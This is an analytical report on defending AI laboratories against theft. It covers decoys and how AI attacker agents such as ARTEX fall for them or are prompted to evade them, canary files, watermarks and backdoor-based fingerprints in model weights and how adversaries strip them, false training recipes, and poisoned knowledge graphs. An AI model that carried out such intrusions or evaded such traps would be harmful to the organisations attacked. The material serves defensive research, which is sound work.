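The human attackers in these experiments got tired, doubted themselves and ran out of time. An AI agent can try many targets at once for very little money, so decoys may affect it differently. Real intruders already use such agents. Roh and colleagues note that the attack program ARTEX came out in July 2026 and that criminals and spies were using it by late August.

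#### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

*Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a 2026 study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 AI models 174 samples of the kind of information an attacker collects, such as file lists and web traffic. Some lines contained real weaknesses and others traps. The models marked the lines they would attack, and the researchers compared these choices with those of 47 human red teamers in an earlier study.

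The models fell for traps 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the humans. Models still attacked 73 per cent of the possible traps they had identified in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98 per cent of cases and fell for 73 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised only 10 per cent and fell for 68 per cent.

The models were better than the humans at identifying real weaknesses, correctly identifying 78 per cent of them compared with the humans' 44 per cent. Traps reduced the humans' attacks on real weaknesses by 22 per cent but did not significantly reduce the models' attacks. The white paper sensibly concludes that decoys are better for detecting AI attackers than for diverting them.

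The 73 per cent figure should be read with caution. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered once, from a fixed prompt, without tools or memory. The models faced no penalty for marking a suspicious line, whereas an attacker that touched a trap in a real intrusion could lose its access. A model that marked everything of interest, including probable traps, might be more careful if mistakes had consequences.

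#### Warning the agent

Other tests suggest that an agent's knowledge of deception matters a great deal, but their results conflict on whether this knowledge helps the attacker or the defender. The security company Tracebit repeated the Tularosa experiment with AI attackers. According to hrbrmstr, merely telling the attackers that there might be decoys sharply reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7.

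Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that attacking agents did better when given a prompt designed to counter deception. With the same models and procedure, the prompt alone raised the attackers' result from 19 to 97 per cent. They concluded that such agents could exploit widely used decoys.

The two findings may be compatible. A bare warning makes an agent hesitate but doesn't show it how to tell a decoy from a real machine, much as happened with the people in the Tularosa Study. A prompt written by someone who understands decoys might show it how. If so, defenders can't count on agents continuing to recognise traps without avoiding them, because an attacker can change a prompt in an afternoon.

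#### Moving an agent into a copy

Roh and colleagues tested the other use of decoys, diverting an attacker once it has revealed itself. An AI system read a web application's source code and planned fake pages and passwords for it. When an attacker used one of these decoys, or attacked at a point the system had predicted, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application with its own storage and a fake secret.

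The researchers then let AI agents attack applications with known flaws, without telling the agents what the flaws were. The table shows how many of the real applications the agents compromised.

| Attacker | Tasks | Without decoys | With decoys and router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40, used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

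Nine of the 40 runs behind the first result of zero compromises were missing or invalid, but none of the recorded invalid runs ended in a compromise either. The true rate of compromise could still be as high as about 12 per cent across the 30 tasks that ARTEX had completed without the defence and that had valid runs with it.

ARTEX successfully attacked the copy in 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router had usually moved ARTEX to the copy within half a minute, after a median of five or six requests. Planning the deception cost a little over $2 per application. Adding an AI model that invented new bait during the attack, along with stricter rules for the router, made no significant difference.

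ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. In 20 of those 30 runs it had not managed to break into anything, and in five it described some other item in the same report as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 did not submit a planted secret in any of its 80 runs. Some agents can therefore pass through a decoy without accepting its contents as genuine, but the comparison can't show that a stronger model is harder to fool, because the agents also differed in their instructions and software.

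Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with simply blocking the attacker at the same moment, which might have protected the real application just as well. If so, the copy's advantage would be that it lets the defender keep watching the attacker. Their test also made routing unrealistically easy, because every request from an attacker came through a single known connection. The router would treat an attacker that changed its address as a new visitor.

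Results for other designs vary widely. In tests that Roh and colleagues cite, a system called AgentSnare lured agents to a decoy host and allowed no real break-ins on 15 tasks. AgentTrap, which placed decoys beside the real weakness, reduced the attackers' success rate only from 96 to 79 per cent.

### Intruders who take their time

ARTEX had 20 to 25 minutes for each task and participants in the Tularosa Study had a day, but spies often stay in a network for months. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that the time limit probably made participants more aggressive and less cautious. They also faced no live defenders and no consequences if they were caught. All of them were American red teamers, and nobody knows how differently a foreign intelligence officer would behave.

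A patient intruder can do better by touching fewer machines. If a share *d* of the machines are decoys and an intruder tries *k* of them at random, the chance that it touches at least one decoy is about

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

If half the machines on a network are decoys, as in the Tularosa study, an intruder that tries five at random has about a 97 per cent chance of touching a decoy. If ten machines in 1,000 are decoys, the chance is 5 per cent, and the intruder would have to try nearly 70 machines for an even chance. An intruder that has stolen a map of the network, as OPM's first intruder may have done, need not choose at random. The company can make contact with a decoy more likely by putting decoys next to its most valuable files, where even a careful intruder has to look.

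The three-person red team's final exercise gives some idea of what more preparation can achieve. The researchers let the team read the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. Its members still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they worked out what triggered an alarm and avoided it, though they had to use older, slower methods. That delay would be useful against a criminal who wants money quickly, but an intelligence service could probably accept it. A large service could also buy the same product and practise on it.

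Decoys that imitate AI infrastructure attract attention. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes an earlier project, HIVE-AI, whose imitation AI services received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 internet addresses in 20 days. An intelligence service that has already chosen and entered one laboratory may not be among those visitors, so the count is weak evidence of how such a service would treat a decoy.

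None of these experiments followed stolen material back to an organisation that tried to use it. When ARTEX reported a fake password, its operator could have found the mistake with one login, but a false research result might take much longer to check.

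## Canary data: marked copies that reveal a theft

Canary data can sometimes show where stolen material went after it left the network, which the decoy experiments were not designed to measure. A company with an intruder on its research servers might use it to raise an alarm when somebody accesses a file, to learn whose copy of a document leaked, or to show that a rival's model contains something stolen. Each use needs a different kind of mark. A file that only raises an alarm can be worthless, but a marked training recipe has to be good enough for the company's own researchers to use.

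### Files that raise an alarm

The simplest canary is an unused password that the company leaves in an old message or a settings file. This canary credential works much like a decoy account, but the intruder can set off the alarm by trying the password after taking the file home, perhaps weeks later. A document can work similarly if it links to an image on the company's server, because opening the document may send the server a request.

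Some model files can also send an alert when somebody loads them. Pickle, a common format for storing models, allows a file to contain code that runs on loading. This is normally a security weakness, since an attacker can hide malicious code there. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* proposes that defenders use this feature to send the alert. A company could put such a file where no employee has a reason to load it. An alert would then suggest a theft and might show which internet address the thief was using.

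A thief who loads the model on a computer with no internet connection will not send a signal, and an intelligence service is likely to take that precaution. The company therefore learns very little if it receives no signal.

### Copies that identify a leak

If twenty researchers need the same document, the company can set a canary trap by giving each of them a slightly different version. When one version turns up where it should not be, the company knows whose copy it was.

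Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend canary traps, such as marked training recipes, to defend against leading state services. The company would slightly alter recipes, parameter settings or internal documents, then watch for the altered versions outside authorised channels. At the same security level, the researchers also recommend marking every copy of critical data with an identifier unique to each user or team.

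The stated purpose of the traps is to identify the user, group or compartment that leaked the material, though the proposal calls them "deliberate misinformation". It lists them under threat detection, alongside monitoring for hidden radios, and does not suggest that an altered recipe should fail. A failing recipe would make a poor trap anyway, because the company's own researchers would be the first to use it. The proposal therefore does not support feeding a rival recipes altered to cause failure.

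A marked copy shows whose version leaked, but that person may have done nothing wrong. If the foreign service took the document through an employee's stolen account, the mark will point to the employee. The security team can still use it to identify which account to examine.

#### How many marks a document needs

Suppose a document has twelve places where either of two wordings would work. The company can then make 2¹² = 4,096 different copies, more than enough to give each of 500 employees a unique one.

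Tracing a leak becomes harder when a thief gets two copies, perhaps through two stolen accounts. If the company chose the wordings at random, the copies will differ in about six of the twelve places. The thief can see these differences and pick a wording for each at random. The resulting text will match each stolen copy in about nine places. An innocent employee's copy will match it at least that well about 7 per cent of the time, so among 500 copies about 36 innocent ones will look as suspicious as the two real sources.

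The company can make this harder by using more places. With 40 places, the thief's text would match each source copy in about 30, and on average fewer than one of the innocent copies among the 500 would match it that closely. But if the thief mixed ten copies, each would match in only about 22 of the 40 places, barely more than the 20 expected of an innocent copy.

Having a language model rewrite the whole document is even easier, and it removes every mark that depends on wording. Marks in the substance, such as a choice between two settings that work equally well, would survive a rewrite. But most documents contain fewer of these, and a rival that adjusts the settings for its own computers will remove them without knowing they were there.

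### Google's trap for Bing

The best-known commercial canary caught Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Search Engine Land's February 2011 article *Google* describes how Google came to suspect that Bing was drawing on its results. In 2010 Google's engineers noticed that when people misspelled unusual words, Bing often listed the page Google had found by correcting the spelling, even though Bing had not corrected it. That October the overlap between the two companies' top results rose markedly.

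Google invented about 100 search terms that nobody would normally type, such as "hiybbprqag", and wrote code to put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for the terms on laptops at home and clicked on the planted pages. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with two features switched on that Google suspected of sending data to Microsoft. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had appeared on Bing for the same terms. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search rankings, compared the terms to "marked bills", NDTV reported.

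Microsoft denied copying. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote that Bing used anonymous records of its customers' clicks as one of more than a thousand inputs. He called the test a "honeypot" attack and likened it to click fraud, which spammers use to manipulate search results. The two accounts are largely compatible, because Google's engineers let Microsoft's software observe their clicks and Bing learned from them.

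Whether Bing singled Google out remained in dispute. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts acknowledged the objection that Bing might learn from clicks on any website. In reply, he cited a Microsoft research paper describing how researchers had extracted about three million spelling corrections from browser logs, apparently by working out how search engines mark a corrected query in their web addresses. A reader suggested a test that could have helped settle the matter, which was to plant a made-up word on an unrelated site, click a link there and see whether Bing picked that up too. Without such a comparison, Google had shown that its results reached Bing, but not that Bing had targeted them.

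The trap also could not measure how much Bing benefited. Cutts explained that Google used rare terms because they were easiest to test, although it suspected the practice affected ordinary searches as well. Bing had plenty of other information for ordinary searches, so Google's influence on them would have been harder to isolate.

Only seven to nine of the 100 planted results appeared on Bing, and Google did not know why the others failed. If each canary independently has an 8 per cent chance of resurfacing, a company that plants one will probably see nothing. With ten, it has a 57 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and it needs 36 to reach 95 per cent. An AI company should therefore plant many canaries, and should not assume that nothing was stolen because a few fail to resurface.

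Few ordinary users would have seen the planted pages, because Google also arranged for each page to stop appearing if its invented term became even mildly popular.

### Marks that pass into a rival's model

Bing's system picked up the planted results automatically, and a language model trained on another model's answers can pick up a mark in much the same way. Such marks are useful against distillation, where the rival never breaks in and so never accesses a canary file.

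The usual method uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, with a new division at every step. The company's model slightly favours green words when it writes. Readers shouldn't notice, but a rival model trained on enough of that output picks up a faint preference for the same words. The company can then prompt the rival model and count the green words in its replies.

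Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple test. Let *γ* be the share of the vocabulary that is green, *n* the number of prompts and *g* the share of replies in which the next word is green. An unrelated model would score as high as *g* with a probability of at most

*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²).

Even a faint preference for green words becomes strong evidence if the company can ask enough questions. If half of the words are green and the rival chooses a green word 55 per cent of the time, *p* is about 0.7 per cent after 1,000 prompts and about one in 70 billion after 5,000.

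However, favouring green words makes the answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this harm by using a stand-in for the rival's model to predict which green words a rival is likely to learn, and favouring those. When the company's model was kept equally accurate on a set of maths problems, their method lowered *p* from 0.09 to 0.01. A company that tested 100 innocent rivals with 0.01 as its threshold would still expect to accuse one of them wrongly.

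#### Marks in the weights

The company can also train a mark into the model's weights, so that anyone who steals the model takes the mark too. Older schemes use a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The backdoor is harmless and makes the model give a prearranged answer to a secret question.

Ordinary further training can remove such marks. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that this training erased one older scheme's mark entirely and made another's unreliable. The mark in *ForgetMark* (2026) fades as further training accumulates, while most of the models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept theirs after further training on two ordinary datasets. Each of these papers promotes its own scheme. A thief who knows about marks will also do more than ordinary training. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues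 (2025) deliberately tried to evade ten recent schemes and defeated nine almost every time, with little loss in the model's usefulness.

Statistical marks like the green words hold up better, but the quality of the writing can suffer badly. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, re-examined a scheme that marks a model's writing only in a chosen language, here French. When the marked model wrote stories in French, its average score from a language model acting as judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The mark had seemed almost harmless because accuracy on French test questions had fallen only from 64 to 61 per cent. Halving the strength of the mark helped but still left the text noticeably worse, and halving it again made the mark too faint to detect reliably.

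Their remedy is to favour a green word only when the model scores it nearly as high as its first choice. This makes the mark fainter in each answer, but the company can combine evidence from many answers. The quality of those answers matters because the company's customers use the marked model, unless the company marks only a copy that it expects someone to steal.

### Recognising a model without planting a mark

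A company that finds an intruder after five months can't mark what the intruder has already taken. It may still be able to recognise a stolen model, because training leaves unintended traces.

One kind of trace comes from the random numbers that a model's weights start with. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare two sets of weights for similarities that models with separate random starts would almost never share. A thief can defeat their basic test by rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Their second test withstands this, and even the retraining of individual layers from scratch, but unlike the basic test, it doesn't give an exact error rate.

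That method requires the suspect model's weights, which a rival has no reason to hand over. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that only requires querying the model. A language model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. The owner knows the training order, so they can check whether the suspect model also predicts the later passages better. If the owner shuffled the training data at random, as developers commonly do, an unrelated model's predictions would not depend on that order, so the owner can calculate the exact chance of a false match.

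Other tests compare what models write. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether a suspect model's outputs match those of the owner's model more often than those of unrelated models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that bring out word preferences specific to one model and the models derived from it.

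| Test | Access needed | Result | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The suspect's weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models | Still worked after 750 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers | Chance of a false match at most about one in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 descendants | Weaker, but still below one in 10,000 after 2.3 trillion more tokens |
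| Hu and colleagues | Answers | Few missed descendants and almost no false matches among about 700 variants | The variants included models with further training |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Found 80–90 per cent of descendants; 5–10 per cent of its matches were wrong | Heavy retraining could hide descent |

These are impressive results for tests that need no preparation, and Kuditipudi and colleagues offer the strongest evidence from questioning alone. Their test was inconclusive mainly for small models that further training had damaged, so in those cases a thief would have escaped detection but spoiled the model. But the result after 2.3 trillion tokens took 256 million tokens of questioning, which a rival could notice and block. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against someone trying to hide a model's origin. Their error rate would also be higher in practice if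 few of the suspect models were really descendants.

Similar methods have already helped in real disputes. Nasery and colleagues recount that the developers of the model Llama3-V withdrew it in 2024 after outsiders used questions to show that it came from another group's work without credit. The same year, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a leaked model from the French company Mistral. A test by Zhu and colleagues confirmed that this model was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

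### Why a canary is easier than sabotage

A canary can be much less convincing than a false recipe meant to waste a rival's computing power. A fake password reveals the theft as soon as the thief tries it, and nearly everything in a marked document is true. Google's planted results were obvious nonsense, but they still exposed the copying because nobody at Microsoft checked them.

A foreign service that steals a marked recipe still has a working recipe, but the company can learn from the mark, and some of what it learns could help with a later deception. If a mark from a stolen file appeared in the rival's model, the company would know that the material had travelled from the hacker to the engineers and into a training run. The CIA is not publicly known to have had a similar way to trace its altered chips after it lost Vetrov. If a document surfaced that the watched intruder had never opened,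 the company would have good reason to look for a second route of theft.

### Thefts that canaries miss

Thefts of algorithmic insights are the hardest to trace. If the rival's engineers read a stolen recipe, understand the idea and write their own program, none of the wording survives, and perhaps none of the settings. An idea that leaks in conversation carries no mark. Tests of whether one model descends from another do not help either, because they look for copied weights. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if its makers trained it on another model's answers.

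The company also has to be able to test the rival's product. Anyone could use Bing, so Google could check its planted terms as often as it liked. A laboratory working for a foreign state might use a stolen model only internally, to write code or help design the next model. The company could not query that model or obtain its weights, so it could not check for the canary data.

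## Misleading research: false training recipes and results

A training recipe meant to set a rival back has to fail, unlike a marked one, and the rival's engineers can test it before they rely on it. The harm false research can do therefore depends largely on how hard it is to check.

### Four kinds of false research

The simplest false report describes a method that does not work. Suppose the AI company leaves the intruder a report claiming that a new way of ordering training data cuts the cost of training by a third. The rival can test this by training two small models, one with the method and one without, and loses only what it spends on the test. One disappointing result may not convince the rival that the report is false, because real methods often deliver less than their inventors measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that combining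 several genuine improvements made a model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Engineers who trust the source might therefore try several variations before giving up.

The company could instead report that a working method failed. A rival that believes the report forgoes the method's savings and has no failed run to make it suspicious, but it can still discover the truth with a small trial. If the method would save $20 million on a large run and a trial costs $100,000, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the report is wrong exceeds 0.5 per cent. By publishing the report, the company also reveals that the method exists, which it would not have done by staying silent.

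The company could also plant a false research priority, such as memos showing that it is moving staff and chips into an approach it considers a dead end. If the rival put thirty researchers on it, at $1 million each per year, it would lose $15 million in six months. The rival can't expose a false plan with a single experiment, but it can compare the plan with whom the company hires, what it publishes and what its next products can do. The approach might also turn out to work. And as with Operation Shocker, a rival that thinks it is behind may spend more on the whole field.

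Finally, the company could plant a method that works in small trials but fails at full size. The rival's own tests would then make the method look sound, and the rival might pay for most of a large training run before discovering the problem. This could do the most damage, but the company would need to know that the method fails at full size, which is expensive to learn.

### How laboratories test ideas

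Developers can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so they make many design choices by testing them on smaller ones. A researcher trains one small model with the existing recipe and another with a single change, then compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and extends the trend to the planned model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

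At that ratio, a trial for a $100 million run costs about $100,000. A laboratory with ten stolen recipes could try them all for $1 million, or 1 per cent of the cost of the run. If an undetected false recipe would waste the whole $100 million, a reliable trial is worthwhile once more than one recipe in 1,000 is false, by the same reasoning as for stolen Soviet technology. Most false recipes would fail in the trial, so the rival would lose little.

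Developers run such trials anyway, because ideas proposed in good faith also fail. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. A rival laboratory's routine trials can therefore expose a false recipe even if the laboratory does not suspect deception.

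Some methods take even less computing power to check. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 methods found in two well-known open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.3 per cent of the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable model in 2023. Nine of the 36 methods needed hardly any operations to test, in many cases because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently. An engineer can check such a method by comparing its answers and running time with those of the original calculation.

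Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in their papers, and confirming that a method still works at scale may take far more computing. The estimates are therefore a better guide to how much computing it takes to expose a useless recipe than to confirm a good one.

Small trials are also sometimes wrong. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how small and large models ranked different recipes for training data. With standard settings, the rankings agreed only modestly (the correlation was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order). They agreed more when the small models were trained with a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step. A false recipe that was only slightly worse than the rival's own might pass such a test, but it would do only slight harm.

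A false claim about a training method is harder to test when it concerns an ability that small models lack, since a small model will fail with or without the method. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for ways to use a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning performance of one with 32 billion. The rival could also apply the method to a large model it already has, but König and colleagues warn that this may measure a different effect from training with the method from the start.

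### Methods that depend on scale

The estimate that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months assumes that those methods help models of every size equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) considered whether some methods help large models more, but found the effect negligible in its data. Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly by training models of up to 29 million parameters, and reached a different conclusion.

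Most of the changes the researchers tried saved less than half of the computing, and small and large models benefited about equally. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The researchers extrapolated this to 352-fold at the computing budgets of 2023. A better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold. Together the two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The largest figures are uncertain because they come from extending trends in tiny models a very long way, but the two changes still made up most of the progress when the researchers varied the key trend by 25 per cent either way.

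Those gains grow with scale, but a deceiver needs gains that disappear as models get larger, and there are examples of these too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The best alternatives to the standard optimizer trained small models faster, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast. Earlier researchers had claimed larger speed-ups, many of which came from tuning the standard optimizer poorly. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that some optimizers, including Lion and Signum, scaled poorly.

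A training choice that is better for a small model can even be worse for a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters learned more from repeating a set of Wikipedia text 36 times than 24 times, but 24 repetitions were better for a model with 80 million parameters. A laboratory could test both of these small sizes for very little money and would notice the reversal.

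None of these failures would ruin a large training run. A rival that used an optimizer whose advantage fades with scale would gain less than it hoped, but would probably still get a useful model. To waste a whole run, a planted method would have to look good at every size the rival tested and then do serious damage at the next size up.

The rival can make this less likely by increasing the size of its trials in steps. For a $100 million run, trials at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full size cost $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. If the flaw first appears in the last trial, the rival has lost $11.1 million and some time. Even if the flaw appears only in the full run, engineers may see the model improving more slowly than predicted and stop early.

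### Knowing that a method will fail

The defender also has to know that the method fails at scale. König and colleagues argue that small runs alone cannot show whether a result will hold for larger ones, and that someone has to check with a larger run. If the company spent $10 million to confirm the failure at a tenth of full size, the rival could discover it for the same amount, or for less if cheaper runs were enough to predict it.

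At least one important error of this kind has occurred by accident. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. The rule put too much of the budget into model size, partly because they had derived it from small models. It worked about as well as the correct rule at the sizes they had tested, but got worse beyond them. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer still following the old rule at 2023 budgets would have needed 3.7 times as much computing for the same result. At that ratio, a $100 million training run would have produced a model that the better rule could have produced for $27 million. It is unclear how many developers followed the old rule.

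A hostile laboratory could hardly have planted the rule in 2020, because the leading experts believed it. But a laboratory that privately discovered the error in 2021 could have benefited just by saying nothing.

The company could get such errors more cheaply from its own failures. If it has already wasted a large run on a method that looked promising in small trials, it could leave the intruder the records of those trials with a false account of the large run. But few companies can have many such failures, and a method that failed for the company might work with the rival's data. König and colleagues cite several cases in which predictions from small models broke down when the training data or other settings changed.

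The rival's models may also be too small for the flaw to matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they kept increasing their computing power. A rival with fewer chips could have more use for methods that work best in small models. If the company planted a method that failed only in models too large for the rival to train, it would have given the rival a working method.

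The company would be in a better position if it wanted to hide a method that it already used successfully in large models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. The company could let the intruder find the genuine but disappointing results of its small trials, and the rival would get similar results in its own small trials. The company would already know that the method worked in large models, so it wouldn't have to pay for another run to find out. This is probably the most practical form of false research, but it does little more than protect a secret, and the company might do that nearly as well by keeping the whole method off the server.

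### Convincing fake documents

The rival will pay for a trial only if someone there thinks the document is worth trying. Researchers at Dartmouth College built WE-FORGE, a system that automatically makes fake versions of technical documents. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system replaces important nouns with related ones, so that the text stays plausible but is likely to be wrong. The system also varies the replacements so that the fakes differ from one another.

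They tested it on ten computer science patents and ten chemistry patents. For each patent, readers saw the original mixed with 12 fakes and ranked the three versions they thought most likely to be real. The table includes results from WE-FORGE and from an earlier system that made half of the chemistry fakes.

| Readers | Patents | Original chosen first | Original among the three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
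| Online workers | Computer science | 23% | 44% |
| Computer science graduate students | Computer science | 31% | 52% |
| Online workers | Chemistry | 12% | 34% |
| Guessing at random | Either | 8% | 23% |

The fakes misled most readers most of the time. But the graduate students, who knew something about the subject, made the original their first choice four times as often as they would have by chance. They spent only about 20 minutes on each set of 13 documents and could only read them. If the documents were training recipes and a trial cost $100,000, a rival could test all 13 for $1.3 million. It could test the three most likely for $300,000, and if its readers were as good as these students, those three would have about an even chance of including the real one.

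The real document is always in the set, so the thief gets the secret along with the fakes. This suits WE-FORGE's purpose, which is to make theft more expensive and leave the thief in doubt. It is a poor way to deceive a rival secretly, because a rival who found 13 versions of the same document would probably suspect that somebody had expected a theft. WE-FORGE also left figures and tables unchanged, so they might contradict the altered text, just as Merlin's drawings did not match his parts list.

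*Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) describes a later system in which a language model chooses replacements that fit the surrounding text. It criticises WE-FORGE for changing only nouns and ignoring their context. More than 40 volunteers reviewed about 1,400 fakes from the experiments. Better writing makes a fake more convincing to readers, but an intruder who trains a model with a false recipe can still discover that it doesn't work.

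As in Shocker and Merlin, convincing fakes reveal some of the truth. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) assumes that a thief will first discard documents that lack the expected key words, and suggests that a fake should share about 70 per cent of its words with the real document, although many of those words will be harmless.

### A database that misleads thieves

A defender may have more success when the thief's software uses the stolen material without anyone checking it. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AURA, a system for protecting a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things. A drug company's graph might record which compounds affect which genes. An AI assistant looks up the relevant links to answer questions.

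AURA adds plausible false facts throughout the graph. An encrypted tag marks each entry as true or false, and the owner's software uses a secret key to discard the false ones before the assistant reads them. A thief who copies the graph without the key gets the true and false entries mixed together.

The researchers tested this on four sets of questions and four language models. Without the key, the assistants gave wrong answers to 94 to 96 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean graph. With the key, they gave the same answers as they had from the clean graph and took at most about 14 per cent longer.

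The false facts were also hard to remove. In one graph, two standard anomaly-detection methods together found only 5.5 per cent of them. The researchers then gave the imaginary thief an unrealistic advantage, a clean-up program trained on the original graph. It removed about 20 per cent of the false facts, and the assistant still got 82 per cent of the questions wrong.

These results are much stronger than WE-FORGE's, but they depend on the thief being unable to check the facts. Wang and colleagues argue that a thief with enough experts to clean the graph could have built its own, and so would have no reason to steal one. This argument is weaker for a rival AI laboratory, which has experts but would still like to save time. Because AURA leaves all the true facts in the graph, a rival that finds three different settings for the same method can also test each of them.

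AURA also protects only against someone who copies the database. An intruder using a researcher's stolen account could ask the company's own assistant questions and get clean answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised user could rebuild the graph this way, but they expect monitoring to detect the many questions this would take.

### Misleading the company's own researchers

Without the key, an assistant inside the company is in the same position as the thief's assistant. If AURA's results carried over, the company's assistant would get nearly everything wrong. A company that lets AI assistants search its research files would have to give the filter to every one of them, including any that an employee sets up for temporary use.

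A filter on searches does not protect a model that the company trains on its files. Once the model has learned a false result, the result no longer carries a tag that a filter could use, so the company has to remove the false files before training. Outside attackers sometimes plant false data to corrupt a model, and a company that trained on its own planted files could do the same damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies review any use of sensitive research as training data and keep the resulting models within the same secure area. They want to prevent leaks, but the review could also catch planted material if the reviewers knew which files were false.

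It is harder to keep planted research from misleading the company's own staff. Suppose a new employee looks up earlier work on ordering training data and finds a planted report that it failed. She drops the idea and tells two colleagues why. When the company later deletes the report, all three still believe it. They are unlikely to discover the error, because a report of failure gives them no reason to run a trial. False reports of failure are therefore the planted research most likely to escape a rival's tests, and also the most likely to mislead the company's own staff for years.

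Keeping the false files on a decoy server that no employee uses would prevent most of this. But an intruder who has been reading the real servers for five months may wonder why none of its usual sources mention the new work. To make the false research convincing, the company may have to refer to it in ordinary messages and plans, where its own people and assistants will read about it.

### The key as a new secret

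People who need the true information must be able to tell it from the false. AURA uses a key to filter out false facts, and WE-FORGE lets an authorised user identify the real document with a private key. A company that planted false reports by hand would at least need a list of them. Such keys and lists are small enough to copy in a moment, so they are much easier to steal than a model's weights.

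The risk of exposing the key grows with the number of users. If 50 people and AI assistants can read it, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one will expose it that year is about 40 per cent. With 500 users, the chance is more than 99 per cent. The company could keep the key on a guarded server that filters requests without releasing it, but an intruder with a valid account could then use the server as an employee would.

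Changing the key after a theft does not protect copies the rival already has, because the old key still works on them. A rival that stole the list of planted reports would also learn that the company had found the intruder, and which of the company's other files were genuine.

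## Misleading models: weakened, backdoored and decoy weights

A rival that steals model weights, unlike one that steals a training recipe, has a finished model that it can test on any question without the company watching. If the AI company expects the intruder on its servers to look for its newest model's weights, it could move the real weights out of reach and replace them with decoy weights, a model file with a false description.

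A decoy file of meaningless numbers could raise an alarm when the intruder copied it, but the rival's engineers would see within minutes that it produced nonsense when run as a model. The decoy has to be a working model to mislead them for longer. The company might use an older or weaker model labelled as the newest, a model altered to fail at certain tasks, or a model with a backdoor.

There is no known public proposal to leave misleading weights like these for a thief. The closest is NVIDIA's idea of a model file that sends an alert, but that file only has to be opened to work. The available evidence comes from related research on detecting backdoors and on spoiling the answers that rivals collect from a public service.

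### An old model under a new name

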